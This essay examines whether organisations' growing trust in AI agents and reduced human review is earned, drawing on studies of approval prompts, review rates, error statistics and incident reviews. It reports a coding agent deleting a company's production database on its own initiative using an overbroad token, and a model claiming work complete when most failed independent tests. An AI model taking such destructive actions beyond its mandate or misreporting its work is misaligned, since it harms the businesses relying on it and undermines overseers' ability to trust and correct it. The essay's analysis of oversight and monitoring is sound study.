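Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code normally asked its user to approve each action. Users could also let it run without asking, and interrupt it while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that both habits were more common among experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750. People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and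 more experienced people in around 9%. (A turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops.)

Experienced users used automatic approval more, which suggests that they were checking less, but they also interrupted the agent more, which suggests that they were still watching. Anthropic thinks they had changed how they supervised it. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

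This is plausible, but the interruptions are weaker evidence of careful watching than they seem. A newcomer who dislikes an action can refuse it when the agent asks, but someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people objected less often overall. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who disliked the agent's work had probably stopped using it before their 750th session, so part of the difference between new and experienced users may come from who stayed rather than from changed habits.

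*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding sessions from real users, found interruptions in 3.5% to 5.2% of Claude Code turns, near the bottom of Anthropic's range. It also found that code people left entirely to the agent introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.2 times the rate of code that people and agents wrote together. This counts against the idea that people hand over only what agents do safely. Closer involvement might not have prevented all of the vulnerabilities, though, because the code people hand over may differ in kind from the code they help write.

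In August Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts with an automated check by default. To justify the change, it reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. The economic view can explain this difference, because one bad plan can waste hours of work and most single commands are harmless. The 97% approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

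Anthropic had a research vendor test whether 1,053 paid participants would notice a dangerous command. Partway through each session, the test replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

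The attention view predicts this decline. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and someone who has just seen 50 harmless prompts has some reason to expect another. Anthropic was also promoting the automated check, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful. Still, if people miss most of the dangerous commands they are shown, approving thousands of commands without noticing a problem is poor evidence that the agent is safe.

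Trust may also grow because the tools improve. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that she read every permission prompt "extremely carefully" when Claude Code was new, and that she has been able to delegate more with later models. In another study, Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent debugging fell by nearly half over seven months. Fewer mistakes would explain the drop, but so would the growth of other uses over that period, such as analysing data and writing documents.

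People who weigh the consequences of errors should also supervise agents more closely on some tasks than on others. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers most often gave agents high autonomy for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and least often for planning (34%) and for security and compliance (39%). This order fits the economic view fairly well, but autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. Developers may differ in how easily they can check the work, or some may be more trusting.

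### Twice the output with less review

Better evidence about a whole organisation comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at an anonymous mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code.

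| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output therefore reached 2.09 times its earlier level, although He and colleagues link only a 1.46-fold increase to AI in their main estimate. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers followed AI-written changes with more bug fixes, but also with more new features, by about as much, so they may just have been busier.

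Someone who thinks the trust was earned could say that the company had been doing more human review than it needed. Even before the change, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything. The company then cut the share with written human comments nearly in half, and an AI tool looked at most of the code. Reverts didn't become more common, though they should have if the missing reviews had been catching many serious faults.

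But people revert a change only if they notice something wrong with it. The revert rate is roughly the share of changes that are faulty multiplied by the chance that someone notices and undoes a fault. If the share of faulty changes doubled while that chance halved, the revert rate would stay the same. Growth in the number of changes can also hide a problem, because the calculation divides this month's reverts by this month's changes, but most of those reverts undo changes from earlier, when there were fewer. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and the difficulty of maintaining the code.

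They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have been rejecting more bad code, or developers may have been abandoning more of what AI wrote for them. In either case, the increase provides little evidence about the quality of the code the company merged.

The flat revert rate makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, which is all He and colleagues claim, but it doesn't show that the company's trust was earned. The company cut back human review because it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before and only 1.5 times as many reviewers, not because a good record had shown that this was safe. Pull requests that still received written human comments could take longer than before, so the company kept up by sending fewer through that kind of review. This looks more like drift under pressure than a decision based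 on evidence, even if it turns out to have done no harm.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose staff pick n outputs at random, check each one properly and find no errors. If a proportion p of all outputs is wrong, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

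Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Sixty clean checks support the claim that fewer than 5% of outputs are wrong. To support "under 1 in 10,000", the staff would need about 30,000 clean checks. At ten minutes each, 60 checks would take ten hours and 30,000 would take 5,000 hours.

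People can easily read too much into a short record. If one in 100 of the insurer's decisions is wrong, 60 random checks will find no errors about 55% of the time. A manager who sees that result would be right to conclude that the error rate is below 5%, but might well think that the system makes no mistakes.

Whether a record is long enough depends on what an error costs. Suppose a check costs c, and reviewers catch a proportion s of errors and save L with each one they catch. Checking then pays if p is greater than c/(sL). Because the reviewers miss some errors, n clean checks support only p < 3/(ns). To show that checking doesn't pay, the organisation therefore needs

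n = 3L/c.

These checks cost nc, or 3L, so an organisation that relies on a clean record alone to justify not checking has to spend about three times the loss from one error.

For the insurer, which pays £5 per check and saves £500 for each error caught, this means 300 checks costing £1,500. Repeating them after every change would cost £39,000 a year, while checking every claim would cost £10,000 a day. At an error rate of one in 100, the reviewers would typically find two or three mistakes among the 300, so the manager would need a larger sample to be confident that checking everything didn't pay. Even so, the insurer could afford to test fairly well whether its trust in ordinary decisions is earned. A company that could lose £10 million through one error would have to spend about £30 million on checks that found no errors, so in practice it can't justify stopping its checks this way.

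### When past outputs mislead

This calculation assumes that future outputs will resemble the ones people checked. The insurer changes something every two weeks and handles at most 28,000 claims in that time, so even if its staff read every claim and found no errors, they would not reach 30,000 before the next change. The old record would still be useful if the change had little effect, but somebody would have to test that. In the burst-pipe case, a shorter prompt was enough to make the earlier record misleading.

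The claims an insurer receives can change even if the system doesn't. Checks from July are weak evidence of how well the intake model reads letters about frozen pipes in January. The same applies if the insurer starts selling a new kind of policy or accepting claims in another language.

Some errors also escape the check. Of the accounts O'Brien and colleagues collected from researchers who use AI to write code, 52.8% mentioned running the code. This can reveal a crash, but a program can run smoothly and still produce the wrong number. Scientists often write code because they don't yet know the right answer, so they may not recognise a wrong one. More experienced programmers trusted themselves more than the AI, and less experienced ones trusted the AI more than themselves, but both groups reported much the same checks. This comparison was based on programming experience, so it doesn't show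 how people's checking changes as they use an AI tool for longer.

If a check can't reveal an error, doing it 30,000 times doesn't help. A check that reveals only some errors supports a weaker claim than one that reveals them all. Suppose the insurer's reviewers noticed only 13.6% of mistakes, the same share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers noticed. Sixty clean checks would then support only the claim that the error rate is below about 36%.

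The rule also treats each output as a separate trial, but a single fault, such as the shortened prompt, can affect thousands of outputs at once. If the manager wants to know how often a change introduces a fault like this, the relevant sample size is the number of changes the insurer has made, not the number of claims it has handled. Suppose the insurer makes 26 changes and handles 730,000 claims in a year, and none of the changes causes a serious fault. This supports only the conclusion that fewer than about 11% of changes do so.

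### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database, on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The founder, Jer Crane, and Railway, the company that hosted the database, agree on the basic events. The agent found a token, a kind of digital key, and used it to send Railway a command that deleted the database's storage volume. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the PocketOS account. Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a command sent directly to its systems took effect immediately.

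Much of the rest comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which Crane posted the following day. He writes that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details didn't match, and decided on its own to fix this by deleting the volume. The deletion took nine seconds. He says he had created the token only to manage web domains, and that Railway never warned him it could do more. Railway accepts that its process for creating tokens didn't make the right level of access obvious.

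Crane's post also said that three months of data were gone and that he had restored an older backup. The claim of lost data was out of date within about a day. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said Railway had recovered the data within 30 minutes of the two men speaking. The disruption was still serious because, by Crane's account, customers were arriving to collect cars while the rental businesses had no record of their bookings.

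Crane calls the agent's explanation of what it had done a confession, because the explanation listed the safety rules the agent had broken. But the model wrote this text afterwards, when he asked for an explanation, so it may fit the events without being a reliable account of what caused them. His claim that the two suppliers' failures made the deletion "inevitable" is also an opinion, which he formed in the middle of a crisis.

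"I thought we were protected," Crane told ABC News. Months of uneventful use could give that impression. If the agent had completed 3,000 tasks for PocketOS without serious harm, that record would support a rate of serious failure below 1 in 1,000 for tasks of the same kind. But if none of those tasks had involved both a login problem and access to a powerful token, the record would give the company almost no evidence about what the agent would do in that situation.

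There was a warning outside PocketOS's own record. On 13 April, another Railway customer had accidentally deleted a production database with the same command (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied to the customer's post that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The customer called it a human mistake, so the command was dangerous whoever sent it.

We can't tell from one deletion how often agents do this, or whether PocketOS was wrong to use one. Crane himself said he would go on using AI every day. But the deletion does illustrate why a company facing a rare but severe failure may do better to limit the damage than to wait for a longer record. Railway now delays every such deletion by 48 hours, so if someone notices in time, the same mistake might cause a few hours' disruption instead of the loss of a database. The delay also reduces L in the earlier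 calculation, so a company needs less evidence before it can reasonably stop checking.

### What would settle it

Researchers could learn much more from blind audits of outputs that organisations have already accepted. An expert would do the task from the original materials, without seeing the system's answer, and then compare the two answers. At the insurer, this means reading the policyholder's letter before seeing the intake record. At the company He and colleagues studied, engineers could examine a random sample of merged changes without knowing which ones a person had reviewed. They would have to look for faults in the changes themselves, because counting reverts finds only faults that someone has already noticed.

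Organisations would need to publish separate figures for each kind of task on error rates, the harm errors cause and the work checking takes. A single average could hide a small group of refusals that are often wrong and do a lot of harm. The audits would also need more than one expert for difficult cases, because experts can disagree about what counts as an error.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends further measurements wherever a firm says that people approve an agent's actions. These include how long people take to approve an action, how often they edit or reject one, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. The firm can also plant incorrect proposals to see whether reviewers notice, while software stops the proposals from taking effect. Anthropic's test was similar, but a firm could run this one with its own staff, who have something to lose.

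If audits found few costly errors among accepted outputs, and people checked more after an update made a system worse, that would support the claim that the trust was earned. If staff missed more planted errors late in the day, on tasks where they knew mistakes were expensive, that would support the attention view. If drift is the cause, an organisation should, over several years, come to accept error rates it would once have rejected. If staff saw that errors had become more common and could have checked more, but didn't see checking more as an option, Luhmann's account of confidence would explain this better than the economic view.

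Audits of ordinary outputs would rarely catch anything like the PocketOS deletion, even with several thousand samples. To measure failures this rare, companies would have to pool their incident reports, including near misses, and record how many tasks their agents had done. Without the task count, nobody can tell whether ten database deletions in a year reflect a high failure rate or heavy use.

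## Second dispute: can understanding be kept at a price organisations will pay?

A blind audit might show the insurer that 5% of its refusals for gradual leaks are wrong, but it wouldn't show the manager why, or which of the five steps to change. Some researchers and programmers think organisations should pay to keep people who can answer such questions. Others would spend the money on testing the system, limiting the harm it can do, and recovering quickly when it fails.

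Storey wants to preserve understanding, and programmers have proposed many ways to do it. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, including Storey, collected remedies from 76 sources, mostly articles by working programmers, and called for tests of these remedies in real settings. People who write about cognitive debt probably worry about it more than most.

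On the other side, *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) draws on a roundtable to predict that agents will hold the knowledge of software engineering, while people hold the knowledge of the organisation and its goals. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) considers codebases so large that neither the agent nor its reviewer inspects the whole system, and therefore concentrates on what surrounds the agent, such as tests, permissions, records and ways to recover.

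The main worry about giving up understanding is that the harm comes late. According to *Epistemological Debt* (2026), it comes when something fails and nobody on hand can do the reasoning needed to repair it. A remedy that only gives a better estimate of the error rate doesn't help anyone make that repair.

### One person who understands every change

Storey suggests that teams require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change, though not the whole system, before it ships. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), she writes that software depends on "sufficient, shared understanding across the team".

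If a developer now spends h hours on a change and would need u more hours to understand it fully, taking that extra time cuts output to h/(h + u) of its current level. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month by April 2026, up from 21.2. If they work 160 hours a month, all of it on pull requests, h is about 3.6.

| Extra time to understand each change | Pull requests per developer each month | Compared with the earlier 21.2 |
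|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3 | 109% more |
| 1 hour | 34.7 | 64% more |
| 2 hours | 28.5 | 34% more |
| 3.9 hours | 21.3 | About the same |

On these figures, the company could add an hour to each change and still keep more than half its gain. The real loss would be larger because developers also do other work, which makes h smaller. The rule also reduces output by a larger share as AI gets faster. If an agent cuts the developer's own part to 15 minutes and understanding the change still takes an hour, the rule reduces output by 80%.

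Whether the hour is worth spending depends on what a failure costs. One programmer quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues contrasts "a ten-minute fix when someone understood the system" with "a four-hour forensic investigation" when nobody does. On those figures, understanding saves 230 minutes per incident, so an hour per change saves more staff time than it takes only if more than about one change in four leads to such an incident. But if a developer costs £50 an hour and an outage costs the company £10,000 an hour, the hour is worth spending even if only about one change in 770 does. This fits the advice of another programmer in the review, who wants especially strong human ownership of logins, payments, data deletion and database changes.

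*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to testing the rule. In it, 78 novice programmers had 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing courses. One group had no AI, another used AI freely, and a third had to explain each block of AI-written code before inserting it. A second AI model scored these explanations and asked guiding questions until they were good enough, which took 2.4 attempts on average. The experimenter then removed all access to AI, planted a fault in each program and gave the programmers 30 minutes to repair it.

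| Group | Average time spent building | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88 minutes, with 42% of the requirements met | 18 of 26 |
| Unrestricted AI | 48 minutes | 6 of 26 |
| AI with required explanations | 65 minutes | 16 of 26 |

Having to explain the code made building take 34% longer, so people could build about a quarter less in the same time, but far more of them could repair what they had built.

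However, the prompt specifically asked how the code handled "state updates", which keep the screen in step with the stored data, and the planted fault was in that part. Of the people in this group who repaired the fault, 64% said the explanations were the only reason they knew where to look. A fault elsewhere might have produced a smaller difference. Participants also attempted the repair straight after building, so the trial can't show how long the understanding lasts.

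The rule suits ordinary code better than AI models. The colleague who shortened the insurer's intake prompt understood the change but couldn't foresee its effect on the model. Somebody has to test a change like that, and tests mainly improve the estimate of reliability. And if only one person understands each change, the team loses that understanding when that person leaves. Storey herself lists knowledge held by only one or two people as a warning sign.

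### Explanations and sources

Designers can make a system explain each answer or cite sources, instead of asking people to study the system. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested both with 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with help from an AI that was right on some and wrong on others. People often agreed with the AI's wrong answers, perhaps because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

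| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Time per question when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 53 seconds |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | 63 seconds |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | 83 seconds |
| All three | 80% | 77% | 86 seconds |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and added about half a minute per question. But people given only sources opened one just 28% of the time or so, and they still agreed with most of the wrong answers.

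*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) suggests that sources reduce the work of checking an answer, while an explanation may make the answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where explanations helped when people could see a path cross a wall. It also fits a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where explanations didn't increase over-reliance and people often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

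Explanations that argue both for and against an answer may also help. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people science and maths problems too hard for most of them to solve, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. Based on the reported accuracy figures, people accepted about 47% of the wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, 53% when they saw only the answer, and 58% when they saw only arguments in favour. Each group had 25 people and judged about 100 wrong answers, so chance could explain these differences. The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. People who saw no explanation did worst on this measure, which seems at odds with the claim that explanations create false trust.

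Outside experiments, people may rarely get a source they can open. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed real conversations with chatbots. About 32% of the answers they examined appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. The records may have lost some links. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers, though the records don't show whether they opened any sources.

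None of this restores much understanding of the system. A source helps someone judge one answer, but the claims manager can't learn from it why the intake model misreads letters. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail restore more of that understanding. Blanchard and colleagues report that such descriptions helped people catch errors in three kinds of task, whereas a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how far medical students followed its advice. A note that the intake model tends to pick the earliest event would help the insurer's reviewers catch its errors, but only once somebody had discovered the tendency, and only until the system next changed.

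### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried a more forceful approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They borrowed from medicine the cognitive forcing function, an interruption that makes someone think before they settle on an answer. In an experiment with 199 people making choices about nutrition, some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

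Later results are mixed. *PaperTrail* (2026), summarising other studies, notes that removing direct answers reduces over-reliance, but often makes tasks take longer and doesn't reliably improve appropriate reliance. People who learn to resist an AI's advice may also resist its good advice.

A gentler version shows people the evidence before the answer. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this in *VArify*, a tool that answers questions about food science from a database of published findings. Six people with experience in the field used it, and some traced problems in an answer back to the evidence or to the way the tool had matched a term. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether they caught more errors than they otherwise would have. They also could not verify information that was missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge. Someone at the insurer who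 saw the intake record and the policy clause, but not the letter, would be in this position.

If the insurer's reviewers had to read each letter and decide the claim before seeing the system's decision, they would do nearly all the work of handling it by hand. Reviewing the 300 daily refusals this way would take the 50 hours a day already estimated. It would keep the reviewers practised at judging claims, the kind of skill Bainbridge thought operators lose, and give the insurer a reliable error rate, but it wouldn't teach the reviewers how the intake step works.

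### Making outputs cheap to check

Checking takes less work if designers plan for it. Programmers quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues recommend never generating more code than a person can review in one sitting, and splitting work into small changes that the team can understand and reverse separately. This limits how much anyone has to keep in mind, but it doesn't address interactions between changes that look harmless on their own.

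Software can also check some properties. Jarmak gives a reason not to rely on an agent's own report that it has finished. In one set of trials, a model submitted work every time, but only 44% of it passed an independent test. The insurer could write a simple program, with no AI, that stops any refusal for gradual damage if the claimant's letter contains the word "burst" and sends the claim to a person. This rule would cost very little to run and would have caught the burst-pipe claim. It would miss the claim if the claimant wrote that the pipe "gave way", and it protects only against mistakes somebody has thought of.

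A quick check can also be less reliable than it looks. Suppose the intake model had to quote the sentence that supports the cause it records. A reviewer could check each quotation in 30 seconds, so 300 refusals would take two and a half hours a day instead of 50. But for the burst-pipe claim, the model might well quote the sentence about the damp patch in February. The quotation would be genuine but would support the wrong record, and the reviewer would need to see what the model left out to catch the error.

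People can avoid repeating each other's checks by recording them. The position paper *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes written records of the reasoning patterns an AI uses, with the evidence for each pattern, its limits, and who has approved it. The proposal resembles Ma's blueprints for scientific papers, and nobody has measured the savings from either. The recorded pattern may also differ from the one the model follows.

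Where checking beforehand is too expensive, an organisation can make actions easy to undo. Jarmak argues that a recovery method must be out of reach of the failure it is meant to repair, so a backup is little use if the agent that deletes the data can also delete the backup. A reviewer's rejection must also stop the change, not just be logged while the change goes ahead. And somebody has to notice a mistake before it can be undone. The insurer can easily reverse a wrong refusal, but not if the policyholder believes the letter and pays for the repairs herself.

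### AI that checks AI

An AI checker can read every output faster and more cheaply than any human reviewer, and it may do better than a tired person. In the test Anthropic commissioned, its automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts didn't become more common as AI tools took on more of the review. Neither result shows what share of ordinary coding faults AI reviewers find, which a company would need to know before replacing human review.

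The main objection is that a checker may share the errors of the model it checks. Liu and colleagues point out that if training has taught a model to make a mistake consistently, sampling it again will reproduce the mistake, and that when AI judges AI there is no outside standard of truth. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, and each checker catches 80% of the errors it can recognise.

| | Errors left after one checker | Errors left after two |
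|---|---|---|
| Checkers can recognise every error, and miss independently | 10 | 2 |
| Half the errors rest on an assumption that all the models share | 30 | 26 |

In the second case, another checker removes only four more errors. Agreement between the checkers would then be misleading, because they would agree most strongly in passing the errors none of them can detect. In Jarmak's extreme example, two graders that pass everything always agree, but their agreement provides no information about the work.

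The objection is weaker when a checker works from different evidence. The insurer's automated check never receives the letter, but an ordinary model that read it might catch the error. Staff can also test a checker by planting known errors, provided these resemble the real ones.

Each checker also adds a layer that someone has to understand. If the insurer adds one, staff must learn what it misses, what it wrongly flags, and how both change when its supplier updates it. The checker would be the system's sixth step, raising the number of pairs of steps that might interact from 10 to 15. When a bad refusal gets through, the manager has two models to investigate. The checker has probably made the system more reliable, but it has also made it harder to explain.

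AI may do more for people's understanding when it questions them. In Sankaranarayanan's trial, a model judged the programmers' explanations, so the experimenters didn't have to employ a tutor for each programmer. Programmers in the collection by Tavantzis and colleagues also use AI to explain unfamiliar code and quiz them on it. One of them warns that a generated explanation is a starting point and can't replace "the team deciding what it believes".

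### Incident reviews

The SNAFUcatchers consortium recommends learning from past failures. After an incident, one or two people gather the logs and chat records, interview those involved and draw up a timeline. A few days or weeks later, a group of anywhere from five to more than 50 people meets for about an hour to go through it. The consortium thinks these reviews correct people's models of the system, because staff repeatedly discover in them that it works differently from how they believed.

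This remedy directly restores people's ability to explain and intervene, and it spreads the knowledge among many of them. It also focuses effort where a gap in understanding has already caused trouble. If 20 people attend a one-hour review and two others each spend eight hours preparing it, the review takes 36 hours of staff time.

The workshop's participants all called such reviews essential, but their companies already ran them, and nobody measured whether attending reviews made later repairs faster. Reviews also can't cover failures that nobody has noticed, and the burst-pipe refusal went unnoticed until the policyholder complained.

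Organisations under pressure often cut reviews short. The hours spent are visible at once, but it is hard to show later that a review helped staff prevent a failure or fix it sooner. SNAFUcatchers reports that attempts to show the "value" of reviews lead companies to spend less on them. Facilitators also feel pressure to produce a list of actions, so they shorten the analysis. One firm responded by holding two meetings about ten days apart and discussing fixes only at the second.

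Large losses can make reviews worse because they attract the interest of senior managers or regulators. The review may then turn into what the consortium calls a "stage play", in which people make prepared statements and avoid certain subjects, so the organisation learns least from its most expensive failures. Even good findings may go unused, and one participant joked that the library of past incidents was "a write-only memory".

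### When an error rate is enough

The best argument for managing reliability is probably that an organisation can sometimes repair a system without understanding it, and can do so at any scale. Suppose refusals for gradual leaks double in the week after a prompt change. The manager can restore the old prompt that afternoon, whether or not anyone later investigates the cause.

It works well when outputs are numerous and similar, errors show up soon, the harm is small or reversible, and a working alternative exists. Paying ordinary claims at the insurer mostly meets these conditions. Sorting customers' emails or suggesting words in a draft would meet them better.

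Restoring an old version doesn't help if the fault has been there from the start, if the supplier has withdrawn the old model, or if the letters have changed but the system hasn't. It also doesn't help the manager decide which of the 18,000 earlier claims to reopen. To work that out, somebody has to know that the prompt mishandles letters with two events. The policyholder also wants to know why the insurer refused her claim, which an error rate of 1% doesn't explain.

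The organisation also needs understanding when it wants the system to do something new, as with Naur's dead programs. A company that manages only reliability may not find out that it has lost this understanding until a new law or product forces a redesign.

### Testing a team months later

Shen and Tamkin's trial and Sankaranarayanan's each covered only a single session, but the dispute is mostly about what teams can do much later, after many more changes.

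A better trial would randomly assign whole teams to different remedies for about six months. One group might have someone explain every change, another might hold regular incident reviews, and a third might spend the same number of hours on tests, monitoring and ways to undo changes. The researchers would track the hours each remedy took and the work it delayed. They would then plant a fault in a part each team had changed months earlier and record how long the team took to notice the fault, whether it found the right cause, and whether its repair broke anything else.

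Teams should face some faults that they can fix by restoring an earlier version and some that they can't. They should keep their AI tools for some of the faults, since they would normally have them in a real incident. The faults should differ from the questions that a remedy has trained people to answer. If teams that had kept their understanding recovered faster even with AI's help, and this saved more than the remedy cost, that would support Storey's position. If the teams that had invested in testing and recovery did just as well on both kinds of fault, organisations would have much less reason to pay for understanding.

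This would be expensive. If 30% of teams in one group repaired a fault and 60% in the other did, researchers would need about 42 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting several faults per team would reduce that number.

A single company could, much more cheaply, plant a fault in a test copy of its own system twice a year and time the repair. Programmers quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues already treat lengthening recovery times as a sign of cognitive debt. The review advises against using measures of understanding to judge individuals, because that would give them a reason to hide what they don't know. The company could instead score the team as a whole, and vary who takes part to see what happens when its usual expert is on holiday.
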